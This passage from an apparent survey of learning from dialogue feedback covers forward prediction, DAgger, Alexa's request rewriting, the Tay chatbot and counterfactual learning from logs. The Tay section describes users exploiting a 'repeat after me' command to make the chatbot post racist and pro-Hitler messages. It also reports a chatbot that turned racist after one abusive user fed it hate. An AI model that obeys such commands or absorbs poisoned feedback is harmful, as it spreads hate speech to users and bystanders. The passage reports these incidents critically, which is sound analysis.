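|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 74 | 87 | 90 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Forward prediction | 99 | 96 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 29 |
| Forward prediction, 25% random answers | 96 | 88 | 94 | 26 | 64 | 99 |
| Forward prediction, 50% random answers | 98 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 99 |
| Forward prediction, balanced data | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Both rules combined | 99 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 97 |

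Reward-based imitation improved steadily and eventually matched the 98% that Weston had obtained from a record in which half the answers were right. Weston's records with fewer right answers had given 81% and 59%. Reward-based imitation did not need random exploration here, probably because the untrained bot's first answers were varied enough to include many different right ones.

Forward prediction learned faster but collapsed in the fourth round. After the third round the bot answered almost every question correctly, so nearly every reply in the next batch was some form of "yes". A network can predict such replies without using the question, so training no longer favoured weights that identified the right answer, and the network came to predict the same thing every time. The resulting bot made many mistakes, which made the replies in the next batch varied again, and it recovered until that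 variety disappeared.

On Task 3, accuracy first collapsed in the second round, from 100% to 19%. Tasks 3 and 6 differ only in their rewards, which forward prediction does not use, so the timing of the collapse probably depends on chance.

Random exploration prevents the collapse by making the bot answer some questions at random, so it keeps making mistakes and receiving corrections. Randomizing a quarter of the answers was not enough, but randomizing half was. That is harmless in a simulator, but few people would keep using a service that answered half their questions at random. Data balancing avoids this problem by grouping the stored replies by type and drawing equally from each group during training, so approving replies cannot crowd out corrections however good the bot becomes. Grouping is trivial with the simulator's set phrases, but human replies must first be clustered by meaning.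 Combining the two rules also helped, since the rewarded answers continue to train p(â) directly when the replies become uninformative.

A deployed system would face the same problem as it improved, because its users would have less to correct. Cobot's most dedicated trainers had already reacted to its improvement by giving less feedback.

### Comments from human teachers

The simulated teacher left out most of what makes human feedback difficult. It had six ways of approving and six of disapproving, never made a mistake, and always replied. Its questions also followed templates. The people on Mechanical Turk worded their questions and comments in many more ways, and one rejected an answer with "There were many options and this one was not among them."

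Li and colleagues first trained the bot on 1,000 human-written questions with known answers. The bot then answered 10,000 more, and the teachers commented on its answers. Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could also add rewards to any share of the bot's correct ones, which let them compare comments with ratings. The table gives percentage accuracy on about 8,000 test questions.

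| Method | No rewards | Half of right answers rewarded | All right answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 33.3 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Forward prediction | 35.8 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| Both rules combined | 43.1 | 44.3 | 44.1 |

Before it received any feedback, the bot was 33.3% accurate, so roughly two thirds of the 10,000 answers would have been wrong. Reward-based imitation learns nothing from wrong answers, and a complete set of rewards added only about four points to the bot's accuracy. The comments added almost ten points when the bot used both rules. Rewarding every right answer as well added only one more point.

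Known answers were still more efficient than comments. A bot trained in the ordinary way reached 42.9% with 5,000 answered questions and 47.6% with 10,000. The 10,000 comments therefore helped about as much as 4,000 extra answered questions. Which is the better choice depends on the cost of each. In a live service, comments may arrive unprompted, but someone has to be paid to look up answers.

To measure what the comments contributed, Li and colleagues replaced them with simulated ones for the same 10,000 answers. With both rules and no rewards, the bot reached 38.2% when the simulated teacher only said yes or no, 45.9% when it supplied the answer in half of the cases, and 47.3% when it always supplied the answer after a mistake. With the human comments, the bot reached 43.1%, better than with yes-or-no replies but worse than with consistent corrections. Forward prediction alone reached only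 18.8% with yes-or-no replies, worse than the bot had done before any feedback. Such replies had looked much more useful on the bAbI stories, perhaps because the stories offered far fewer possible answers than the films.

These teachers knew the correct answers and also had unusual reasons to be helpful. The instructions said the researchers would reject work that repeated the same phrases and might pay bonuses for good comments. The researchers collected only one batch of human comments, so the experiment stopped before the point where forward prediction had collapsed in the simulator. A second round of 10,000 questions, with simulated comments, raised accuracy from 47.8% to about 50%.

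### When to ask a question

In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) had the bot ask for help before answering, instead of learning of its mistake from comments afterward. They identified three reasons to ask: the bot may not understand the question, may not know which of its facts are relevant, or may lack the fact it needs.

The simulator created each of these situations. It misspelt words, as in "Which movvie did Tom Hanks sttar in?", and used different misspellings for training and testing so that the bot could not memorise them. In other tasks it removed facts from the database. The bot could then ask "What do you mean?", check whether a fact was relevant, or say that it did not know and ask for the answer. When the bot asked for a missing answer, the teacher supplied it, moved on to five unrelated questions and then returned to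 the original one. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for a version of the memory network adapted to handle unfamiliar words.

| The bot's problem | Never asks | Asks in training and testing | Asks in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt question | 75.4 | 88.9 | 64.0 |
| Unsure which fact is relevant | 88.8 | 98.7 | 85.2 |
| Fact missing | 33.9 | 88.4 | 15.4 |
| Every mention of the answer missing | under 1 | 88.5 | under 1 |

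The largest gains are the least surprising, because in the last two situations the teacher has already told the bot the answer. The bot has to remember the answer through the intervening questions and connect it with the original question, which is harder than copying but much easier than working the answer out. It also uses the teacher's words within the same conversation, whereas forward prediction changes the network's weights and so affects later conversations as well. The last column shows that a bot that could always ask during training did worse without help than one that had never asked. The figures generally overstate performance somewhat, because Li and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and reported the best result.

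People lose patience with a bot that asks about everything, so the researchers also trained one to decide when to ask. It earned +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and lost an amount c, between 0 and 2, if it had asked a question. With a probability p of being right unaided, the expected reward is 2p − 1. If asking raises that probability to q, the expected reward becomes 2q − 1 − c. Asking therefore pays when

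q − p > c / 2

Going by the accuracies in the table, a bot should ask for help with a misspelt question only if the cost of asking, c, is below 0.27, since help raises its accuracy by 13.5 points. When every mention of the answer is missing, it should ask if c is below about 1.75.

Nobody gave the bot this rule or the probabilities. It had one policy for deciding whether to ask and another for answering, and REINFORCE trained both on the total reward:

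∇J ≈ (r − b) · ∇ log [p(ask or not) × p(answer)]

Training worked better when the bot learned to answer before it learned when to ask for help. This makes sense, because the value of help depends on how well the bot does without it.

The trained bots behaved much as the inequality predicts. The researchers compared a "good student", which had all the facts and correctly spelt questions, with a "poor student", which always had something missing, and a "medium student", which had something missing half the time. The poor student always asked when the penalty for asking was low, and asked less often as the penalty rose. The good student stopped asking at a lower penalty, and it never needed to ask about the wording of a question. As the poor and medium students asked less, their accuracy fell.

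The human version of this study tested whether asking helps, but not when to ask. People on Mechanical Turk wrote about 10,000 training dialogues for each of two tasks. Asking raised accuracy from 71.2% to 77.4% when the bot was unsure which fact was relevant, and from 30.8% to 79.7% when the fact was missing. A network trained on more than 100,000 simulated dialogues scored 71.4% and 78.8% on the same human test questions. The much smaller human set was therefore more useful, though clearly so only on the first task. Training on both gave the best results, 79.2% and 82.5%. The researchers always set the penalty for asking, and did not measure how soon real people become annoyed by questions.

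### One-word answers from a list

The NeurIPS reviewers doubted that forward prediction would work in real conversation. Weston described the work as language learning, but his system answered factual questions with a single word or name. One reviewer asked whether the list of candidates was fixed and, if so, how the method could work in open domains. Another found it hard to see how the method would extend to several turns, and pointed out that reinforcement learning already accounts for later consequences through its value function. Several objected to the scripted feedback, and one stressed that the learner only watched another student's conversations.

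The Mechanical Turk experiment at least partly addresses the last two complaints. The bot's own answers prompted the comments, and the comments helped even though people wrote them in their own words. It does not address the other complaints, because the bot still chose from words in a film database and each exchange ended with the teacher's first reply.

Later researchers applied the idea beyond fixed lists and factual questions. A "self-feeding" chatbot used it for small talk, and *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to predict written criticism token by token, so that they need no list of possible replies. In the early experiments, "no" was informative about *Licence to Kill* because a database determined which answers were right, but small talk has no such standard. A remark about someone's weekend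 has many acceptable replies, and a partner who dislikes one may not say what would have been better.

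## Corrections: showing the agent the right action, 2018–2020

A cinema booking can be judged right or wrong by its film, day and number of seats, so a teacher can point out exactly what the agent should have understood or done. But a booking takes several turns, so an early mistake can change the rest of the conversation. This could not happen in the exchanges about films, where the agent gave only one answer.

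### How mistakes compound

The simplest way to train a booking agent is to have it imitate recordings of competent agents. Competent agents make few mistakes, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from one. If the trained agent notes Monday when the caller said Sunday, the conversation enters a state the recordings hardly cover. The agent is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the conversation even further from the recorded ones. Researchers use the term covariate shift for this mismatch between the situations an agent sees in training and those it meets in use.

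Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly such errors can add up. Let T be the number of turns and ε the probability of a wrong action in the states that the expert reaches. If a bad turn costs at most 1, then

cost(learner) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of turns while the conversation is on course, and never recovers from one. It will spend an average of 1.0 turns off course in a 10-turn dialogue and 3.7 in a 20-turn dialogue, more than three times as many.

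Ross and Bagnell worked with video games, but the argument applies to any task in which one action affects the next situation. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called dataset aggregation, or DAgger:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act for itself, mistakes included.
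3. Have the expert label each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

The expert can also take some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not spend all its time in hopeless situations. With enough rounds, the learner's extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

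Suppose the agent in the example still makes a mistake on 2% of turns but has learned to repair it on the next turn, so each mistake spoils two turns. It now loses about 0.4 turns in a 10-turn dialogue and 0.8 in a 20-turn dialogue, so doubling the length only doubles the loss. The agent cannot repair some mistakes, such as charging the caller for the wrong tickets. For these mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

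Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. With ordinary imitation, more laps from a human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were similar and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. The gain was smaller in a task closer to language, reading handwritten words letter by letter with the previous guess as a clue. Accuracy was 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger.

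The quadratic growth is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a guarantee for plain imitation that does not depend on task length. The guarantee applies when training maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Neural dialogue agents are usually trained this way, but human agents are seldom that consistent, since one may ask for the day first and another for the number of seats.

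### Teaching a ticket-booking agent

*Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (Liu, Tür and colleagues, 2018) applied DAgger to a neural agent that books cinema tickets. Each time the user speaks, the network updates its representation of the conversation and assigns a probability to every possible film, cinema, date, time and number of tickets. It looks up the most likely values in a database and chooses an action, such as confirming the date. A template turns the action into a sentence.

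The first of three training stages was supervised learning on 100,000 dialogues averaging 8.4 turns. A scripted agent and a simulated user generated the dialogues, and people reworded the user's lines. The network learned to predict the user's true goal and the next action at every turn.

In the second stage the agent held its own conversations, and at each turn a teacher corrected any details it had tracked wrongly. If the agent had recorded Monday instead of Sunday, for example, the teacher would change the date. Liu and colleagues added the corrected dialogues to the training set and trained the network on the enlarged set. They describe a teacher who can also demonstrate the right action, but in their experiment the teacher corrected only the agent's record of what the user wanted.

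Checking every turn takes a lot of work, so the third stage used REINFORCE with a reward for success at the end of the dialogue. To succeed, the agent had to track every detail correctly, confirm them with the user and make an offer that the user accepted. The agent earned 15 points for success and lost one for each turn, with a limit of 15 turns. A booking completed in eight turns therefore scored 7, while a failure that ran to the limit scored −15. Like a thumbs-down on a whole reply, this reward does not show which part of the dialogue went wrong.

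After supervised training, the agent had all five details right 84.57% of the time on a fixed test set, but only 50.51% of the time in conversation with the simulator. Part of this drop came from compounding errors, and part came from the simulator using wordings that the agent had not seen in training. After 500 taught dialogues, accuracy rose to 67.47%, recovering about half of the loss. The experiment does not separate the benefit of learning new wordings from that of practising in states created by the agent's own mistakes.

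Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate further. It also helped the agent that skipped the teaching stage, but the taught agents completed more bookings. An agent trained by reinforcement learning alone still had a very low success rate after 10,000 simulated dialogues. Liu and colleagues think the task was too complex to learn from scratch, since the agent had to learn to understand language and plan a booking at the same time.

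Of the agents trained with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning, the one without teaching needed the fewest turns for a successful booking. This low count was misleading as a measure of quality, because the agent handled easy requests well but failed on the harder ones, which take more turns.

A simulator played both the user and the teacher during the teaching and reinforcement stages, so the corrections took no human effort and were not affected by misunderstanding or impatience. Afterwards, workers on Mechanical Turk read 100 conversations between the simulator and each version of the agent, and scored every system turn from 1 (frustrating) to 5 (the best way to help the user). The mean score was 3.99 after supervised training, 4.38 after 1,000 taught dialogues and 4.60 after reinforcement learning was added. Readers evidently found the later versions' replies more helpful,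 but the study did not test whether real customers would find it easier to book a ticket.

A human teacher would have to check about 4,200 turns in 500 dialogues of average length. *A Survey on Dialog Management* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes two systems from 2019 that need less human work. The Incremental Dialogue System estimates its confidence before each reply and asks a person to choose or write the reply if that confidence is too low. The other system passes difficult conversations to customer-service staff and treats their answers as correct. Both save effort only if they can detect when they are likely to be wrong.

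Developers of language-model agents have recently returned to DAgger, with a stronger model as the expert. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, trained agents to fix software bugs, a task that can take up to 80 turns. They found that the student's runs drifted further from the expert's as a task went on, as the theory predicts. They therefore let the student begin each task and had the expert take over at a random point within the first 30 turns. Agents trained on the expert's part of the successful runs solved 13–14% more test problems, in relative terms, than agents trained to imitate complete expert runs.

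In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had the teacher label every turn, as in the original algorithm. Their two small models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, beating the best competing training method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. Correcting a learner in the situations it creates for itself therefore still helps with current agents, though in these experiments no person had to supply the corrections.

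### Rephrased requests to Alexa

Users of voice assistants also correct mistakes without being asked. A customer who asks Alexa, Amazon's assistant, to "play Imagine Dragons" may be told that it can't find "maj and dragons". Some customers then repeat the request more clearly. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019) describe a system that learns from these second attempts. Before Alexa interprets a failing request, the system replaces it with a wording that works.

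The researchers collected three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between requests. Alexa's language software turned each request into a structured interpretation, so that "play *Despicable Me*" and "put on *Despicable Me*" counted as the same request. A session counted as a failure if the customer said "stop" and made no further request, or gave up after Alexa could not carry out a request. All other sessions counted as successes.

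The sessions form an absorbing Markov chain, a Markov model that eventually reaches a state it cannot leave, which here is either success or failure. The researchers counted how often one interpretation followed another and put the resulting probabilities in a table Q. They scored each possible rewrite of request s as request t by

score(s → t) = P(success | t) · N(s, t), where N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

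I is the identity matrix, and N(s, t) is the expected number of times that a customer who starts with s reaches t, over paths of any length. The system chooses the t with the highest score. If that t is s, it leaves the request unchanged.

In the researchers' example, customers want the album *Despicable Me*, but Alexa hears "stickable me". This interpretation, A, has four equally likely next steps: another attempt at A, failure, or one of two other wrong interpretations, B and C. B and C always lead to the right album, D, which always succeeds. A customer at A has a 1/2 chance of moving to B or C and a 1/4 chance of repeating A, so the score for D is (1/2) / (1 − 1/4) = 2/3. Since A never succeeds directly, the system rewrites it as D.

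The full model had about a million interpretations, too many to invert the matrix directly. But about 97% of interpretations reached success or failure within roughly five steps, so the researchers solved a small local problem for each one. The system recalculated its rewrites daily and stored them in a lookup table, which kept the delay for customers short.

Annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 rewrites to be accurate. A neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful requests was accurate on only 55.2% of the same requests, although it could rewrite requests that the lookup table did not contain. In a live comparison of over two weeks, rewriting reduced the rate of defective responses by more than 30% compared with leaving requests unchanged. After three months, 11.8 rewrites made things significantly better for every one that made them significantly worse. According to Amazon Science's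 *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects*, the system was correcting millions of requests a week.

A separate model identified these defects, rather than customers reporting them, by estimating dissatisfaction from the request, Alexa's response and other signals (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2021, *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents*). Amazon staff had labelled a limited set of examples to train this model. The 30% figure therefore measures a fall in predicted dissatisfaction on real traffic.

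### When a second request is not a correction

The logs also contain second requests that were not corrections. The system learned to rewrite "play Carter Five by Lil Wayne" as "play Carter Four by Lil Wayne", possibly because the newer album had been unavailable for a while and customers had settled for the older one. It also turned "play swaggy playlist" into "shuffle my songs", a vague request that people fall back on after several failures. In both cases the last request succeeded, but it was not what the customer had originally wanted.

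Amazon added a check that ran every four hours and removed rewrites that seemed to do worse than the original requests. In a sample of 921 rewrites, about 6.4% were bad. The part of the check that predicted problems from a request's content caught only about 13% of the bad ones, and roughly a quarter of the rewrites it removed were fine. These figures count each distinct rewrite once, however many customers used it.

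Successful rewrites created another problem by changing the feedback in later logs. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of customers who want the song "Team" by Lorde, which Alexa often transcribes as "theme". Once the system rewrites "play theme" as "play team by Lorde", customers stop rephrasing the request. The log now shows "play theme" succeeding, so the system drops the rewrite as unnecessary. Customers then start rephrasing again, and the cycle repeats.

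The system could instead treat its own rewrites as steps in the customer's session, but then a bad rewrite would make a good request look faulty. If Alexa changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", the customer's complaint counts against the original words. The 2022 version therefore estimates whether each rewrite improves on the original request and weights the two readings of the log accordingly. In a live test of nearly six weeks, it reduced defects by a further 23–31%, depending on the language. It still struggled with rare and personal requests, for which it had little evidence.

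### Cost, information and noise

Rephrased requests are easy for developers to collect because customers make them for their own benefit, but each one follows a failure that a customer had to put up with. Liu and colleagues' method needs a teacher to check the agent's understanding at every turn. Later developers asked people for similar effort when they invited users of the chatbot BlenderBot to suggest better replies, or collected people's edits to text written by a language model, known as post-edits.

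The extra work produces more precise information. A teacher can mark the date as wrong and the film as right, and a single correction is enough to create a training example. A rephrased request shows a complete alternative but doesn't identify the error, and Amazon needed several customers to follow similar paths before it could trust the pattern. The corrections also train a network that can apply them to new wordings, whereas an entry in Alexa's table fixes only the request it was made for.

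Amazon's evidence is stronger in one respect, because its system had to handle real customers who changed their minds, gave up or accepted a substitute. Liu and colleagues' results do not show how much the benefit of teaching would shrink with human teachers. However, pooling data from many customers, like pooling callers' ratings, removes only random noise, so a substitute that many customers settle for still looks like a correction.

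Alexa's method also works only if some customers have already found a request that succeeds, whereas a teacher can supply an answer missing from the log.

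## Learning from logged feedback without exploring, 2016–2020

Amazon derived Alexa's rewrites from stored logs and removed those that seemed harmful, so no single customer could immediately change the service for everyone else. A system that updates itself after every conversation lacks this protection. Kreutzer and colleagues illustrate the danger with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, though it is not certain that learning from users caused Tay's failure.

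### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016, as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. The company said that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, some praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline after less than a day.

Many of Tay's worst tweets were copies of what users had typed. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that anyone could make Tay post a message by telling it to "repeat after me". According to a reconstruction on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), users of the message board 4chan had been provoking Tay for nearly six hours, with no lasting effect that the blog's author could find, when a Twitter user discovered the command by accident. Five minutes later, someone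 posted instructions on 4chan. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows a user who tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark, failed, and then used "repeat after me".

Other offensive tweets were in Tay's own words. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge took such replies as a sign that Tay was learning from some of the abuse. But Microsoft had built Tay from public data, and a program that combines phrases from a large body of text can produce a sentence like this without learning anything from its users.

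Accounts differ on how much Tay learned. BuzzFeed News reported that it absorbed hate speech and began to produce it unprompted, and Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, describe it as learning from Twitter users. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called the extent of the learning unclear. *Exploring Possibility Space* at first assumed that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's vocabulary, but withdrew the claim after a search found no later tweets that reused them. It was written without access to Tay's code.

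Microsoft did not disclose whether users' messages had changed Tay's model that day. The company first said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". In its apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), it blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it did not name. The "repeat after me" command would have been a flaw even in a chatbot that never learned.

Abusive users can corrupt a system that learns live. *Exploring Possibility Space* quotes a developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after launch, and who traced the change in the logs to one particularly vitriolic user. Honest feedback can also do harm. Kreutzer and colleagues warn that the policy can easily get worse if the system blames the wrong part of its output for a bad rating, or if the rating itself is misleading. Storing the feedback first gives developers time to filter it and to test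 the retrained system before releasing it.

### Reweighting the log

Sokolov and colleagues' 2016 translation experiments used online learning. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) showed in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* how to improve a translation system from the log of an older one. This is called counterfactual learning because it requires estimating what would have happened if a different policy had chosen the outputs.

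The log holds n records, each with an input xₜ, the output yₜ that the logging policy μ chose, and the reward rₜ. The developer wants to know the expected reward of a new policy π. Averaging the logged rewards gives the expected reward of μ instead, because the outputs that μ favours fill the log. Multiplying and dividing by μ shows how to correct for this:

Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) = Σ μ(y | x) · [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)] · r(x, y)

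The right-hand side is an average over outputs that μ produces, which is exactly what the log contains. Statisticians call the resulting estimate inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity is the probability with which μ chose the output:

J_IPS = (1/n) Σ rₜ · π(yₜ | xₜ) / μ(yₜ | xₜ)

Suppose a system has to translate the German word *Bank*, which can mean a bank or a bench, in a sentence about a park. In 100 requests, it chooses "bank" 80 times, for a reward of 0, and "bench" 20 times, for a reward of 1. The average reward in the log is 0.2. A new policy that chooses "bench" 90% of the time would earn 0.9. The formula gives the same figure, because each "bench" record gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and 20 × 4.5 / 100 = 0.9. If the system had chosen "bench" only once in the 100 requests, that record would have a weight of 90, and a careless rating of 0 instead of 1 would lower the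 estimate from 0.9 to 0.

Commercial translation services usually show every user the most probable output, to avoid showing worse ones. With this deterministic logging, all 100 records in the example would contain "bank" and a reward of 0, and the formula would give 0 for every new policy.

Langford, Strehl and Wortman proved in 2008 that counterfactual learning is impossible unless the logging system sufficiently explores the possible outputs. In the example, the log would be the same whether users would have liked "bench" or disliked it, so no algorithm could tell which was true. Strehl and colleagues showed in 2010 that a system that changes over time can supply the missing variety, since its successive versions show different outputs. Lawrence and colleagues thought this didn't help with commercial translation systems, because companies seldom change them.

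### Learning from a log without variety

Lawrence and colleagues thought the situation was less hopeless than the proof implied, because the same words recur in different sentences. "Bench" may never appear in the log for the sentence about the park but may appear, with a good rating, for a sentence about a garden. If the model scores translations by features that many sentences share, the rating in one sentence affects its choices in others. They called this implicit exploration. Chapelle and Li had seen something similar in online advertising in 2011. The variety of visitors and web pages made learning possible there, even though the system always picked the advertisement it rated highest.

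With deterministic logging, every output in the log had a propensity of 1, so inverse propensity scoring reduces to an objective that Lawrence and colleagues call deterministic propensity matching:

J_DPM = (1/n) Σ rₜ · π(yₜ | xₜ)

This no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's reward. A more immediate problem is that training teaches the policy to copy poor outputs as well as good ones, because raising the probability of any output with a reward above zero raises the objective. For example, suppose a log contains two outputs, for two different inputs, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.1. If the new policy gives each output a probability of 0.5, the objective is (0.5 + 0.05)/2 = 0.275. If both probabilities rise to 1, the objective doubles to 0.55.

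The first remedy is to divide by the total probability that the policy gives to the logged outputs:

J_SN = Σ rₜ · π(yₜ | xₜ) / Σ π(yₜ | xₜ)

This self-normalised objective stays at 0.55 when both probabilities rise from 0.5 to 1. If the first is 1 and the second falls to 0.1, it reaches 1.01/1.1, or about 0.92. Its gradient shows why:

∇J_SN = Σ (rₜ − J_SN) · ∇π(yₜ | xₜ) / Σ π(yₜ | xₜ)

Each output now gains probability only if its reward exceeds the current weighted average, which plays the same role as the baseline in REINFORCE. Dividing by a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the numerator also makes the estimate less noisy, but introduces a bias that shrinks as the log grows.

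Self-normalisation also has a weakness, which the last row of this table shows. The final column subtracts the average reward, a remedy described below.

| Probability of the output with reward 1.0 | Probability of the output with reward 0.1 | Plain | Self-normalised | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
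| 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

A policy that almost never produces the good output can still get a perfect self-normalised score if it never produces the poor one. Lawrence and colleagues point out a related problem in larger logs, where a policy can maximise the objective by copying only the outputs with the highest reward. An output with a reward of 0.9 may be an excellent translation of a difficult sentence, but such a policy would avoid it if perfect translations of easy sentences had earned higher rewards.

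Self-normalisation is also awkward for neural networks, which train on small batches of examples, whereas the sums in J_SN run over the whole log. Within a batch that happened to contain only poor outputs, the least bad of them would count as good. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, therefore calculated the denominator over the whole log but with the network's weights from an earlier point in training, w′, and refreshed it only from time to time. For a batch of m records,

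J_OSL = [(1/m) Σ rₜ · π_w(yₜ | xₜ)] / [(1/n) Σ π_w′(yₜ | xₜ)]

This "one-step-late" version takes little compute, but it loses much of the benefit of self-normalisation. The denominator does not depend on the current weights w, so it changes the size of each training step but not its direction, which is the same as under the plain objective. In the example, the denominator starts at 0.5. Until the next refresh, the objective is 1.1 if both outputs have probability 1 and only 1.01 if the poor output has probability 0.1, so training still raises the poor output's probability. Lawrence and Riezler acknowledge that the formal justification no longer applies and rely on the method's results in practice.

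Subtracting the average reward r̄ is simpler:

J = (1/n) Σ (rₜ − r̄) · π(yₜ | xₜ)

In the example r̄ is 0.55, so the two outputs count as +0.45 and −0.45, and training raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. This works in small batches because r̄ depends only on the rewards. Like any baseline, subtracting r̄ also discourages outputs with a reward of zero. But it compares outputs for different inputs, so training makes a translation that scores 0.5 less likely even if nobody could have translated that sentence better.

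### Filling the gaps with a reward model

When these objectives lower the probability of a poor output, they give no indication of what the system should produce instead. A reward model r̂ can supply one by scoring outputs that the old system never showed. The doubly robust objective combines its predictions with the actual ratings:

J_DR = (1/n) Σ [ (rₜ − r̂(xₜ, yₜ)) · π(yₜ | xₜ) + Σ r̂(xₜ, y) · π(y | xₜ) ], where the inner sum runs over all outputs y.

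The inner sum is the new policy's expected reward under the reward model, and the first term corrects the model's error on the rated output. With random logging, the first term is also divided by the propensity. The estimate is then right on average if either the propensities or the reward model is correct, which explains the name.

With deterministic logging, only half of this protection remains. The prediction for the logged output cancels out, so the formula uses the real rating for that output and the predicted reward for every other output. Suppose the output with a reward of 0.1 has an alternative for which the model predicts 0.8. Training will move probability to the alternative, which is an improvement if the prediction is roughly right. If the model predicts 0.9 for a nonsensical translation, training will move probability there instead, and nothing in the log will correct it. Henderson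 and colleagues had met the same problem in 2008 in flight booking, where the value of some actions was overestimated.

### Translation with simulated ratings

Lawrence and colleagues tested these ideas on pre-neural, statistical translation systems. A German–English system, trained on parliamentary proceedings, web pages and news commentary, had to adapt to TED talks. A French–English system, trained on parliamentary proceedings, had to adapt to news. Before adapting, the systems translated 122,000 sentences from the talks and 30,000 from the news and logged the top translation of each. The researchers simulated the ratings with BLEU, as Sokolov and colleagues had done.

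Their reward model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of several decision trees, in this case ten. It was crude. For a single sentence it missed the true score by an average of 15 BLEU points on the talks and 11 on the news, although over the whole log the errors nearly cancelled. To limit its influence on the noise, the researchers multiplied its predictions by a factor

c = Cov(r, r̂) / Var(r̂)

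and compared this with leaving c at 1. They also self-normalised the first term of the doubly robust objective, and they restricted the candidate translations to the system's own 1,000 best, which keeps out most nonsense. The table gives BLEU on test sentences.

| System | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Self-normalised objective | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| With reward model, c = 1 | +1.41 | +1.05 |
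| With reward model, c calculated | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Tuned on the reference translations | +2.82 | +2.81 |

The best method achieved 72% of the possible gain on the talks and 40% on the news, although it used only one score per sentence and no correct translations. The reward model added more than a point on the talks, despite its large errors on individual sentences.

The researchers then sampled the old system's outputs according to their probabilities, as the theory requires. On the talks, the best gain was 2.09 points, almost the same as with deterministic logging. Most of the other comparisons showed no significant difference either. Lawrence and colleagues concluded that logging only the top output is acceptable.

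That conclusion rests on favourable conditions. The simulated rater was perfectly consistent and used the same measure as the final test. The researchers also chose the learning rate and when to stop training by checking BLEU on 1,000 to 3,000 sentences with reference translations, so a company using their method would still need some correct translations. Stopping early is also a way to avoid the worst effects of a flawed objective.

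Estimating a new system's quality from a log was harder than using the log to improve a system. Lawrence and colleagues used 10,000 randomly logged sentences to estimate the quality of the system tuned on references, with three estimators in each of the two domains. In five of the six cases, the estimate was wrong by at least 4 BLEU points, about twice the largest gain from learning. Errors that large meant a developer could not rely on the log to tell whether a retrained system was better than the old one.

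### Map questions and human judgements

Lawrence and Riezler moved from simulated ratings to human ones, and from linear models to a neural network. Their system translated English questions into queries for OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-run map database. Few people can read the query language, and checking the answers is no easier. For example, the database lists 951 hotels in Paris, a count that a user has no practical way to verify.

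The researchers therefore had a program turn each query into a short list of plain statements about details such as the town it searched, the kind of place it looked for and whether the user wanted a number or a location. The user marked each statement as right or wrong and could read a description of any unfamiliar map label. The program converted these marks into rewards of 1 or 0 for the corresponding tokens in the query. Unlike Liu and colleagues' teachers, who had to supply the correct date or film, these users only had to find the errors.

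Nine recruited users judged 995 queries, one user per query. They took 16.4 seconds per query on average, and less than 10 seconds for 728 of them. They approved every statement for 531 queries.

With token rewards, the objective becomes

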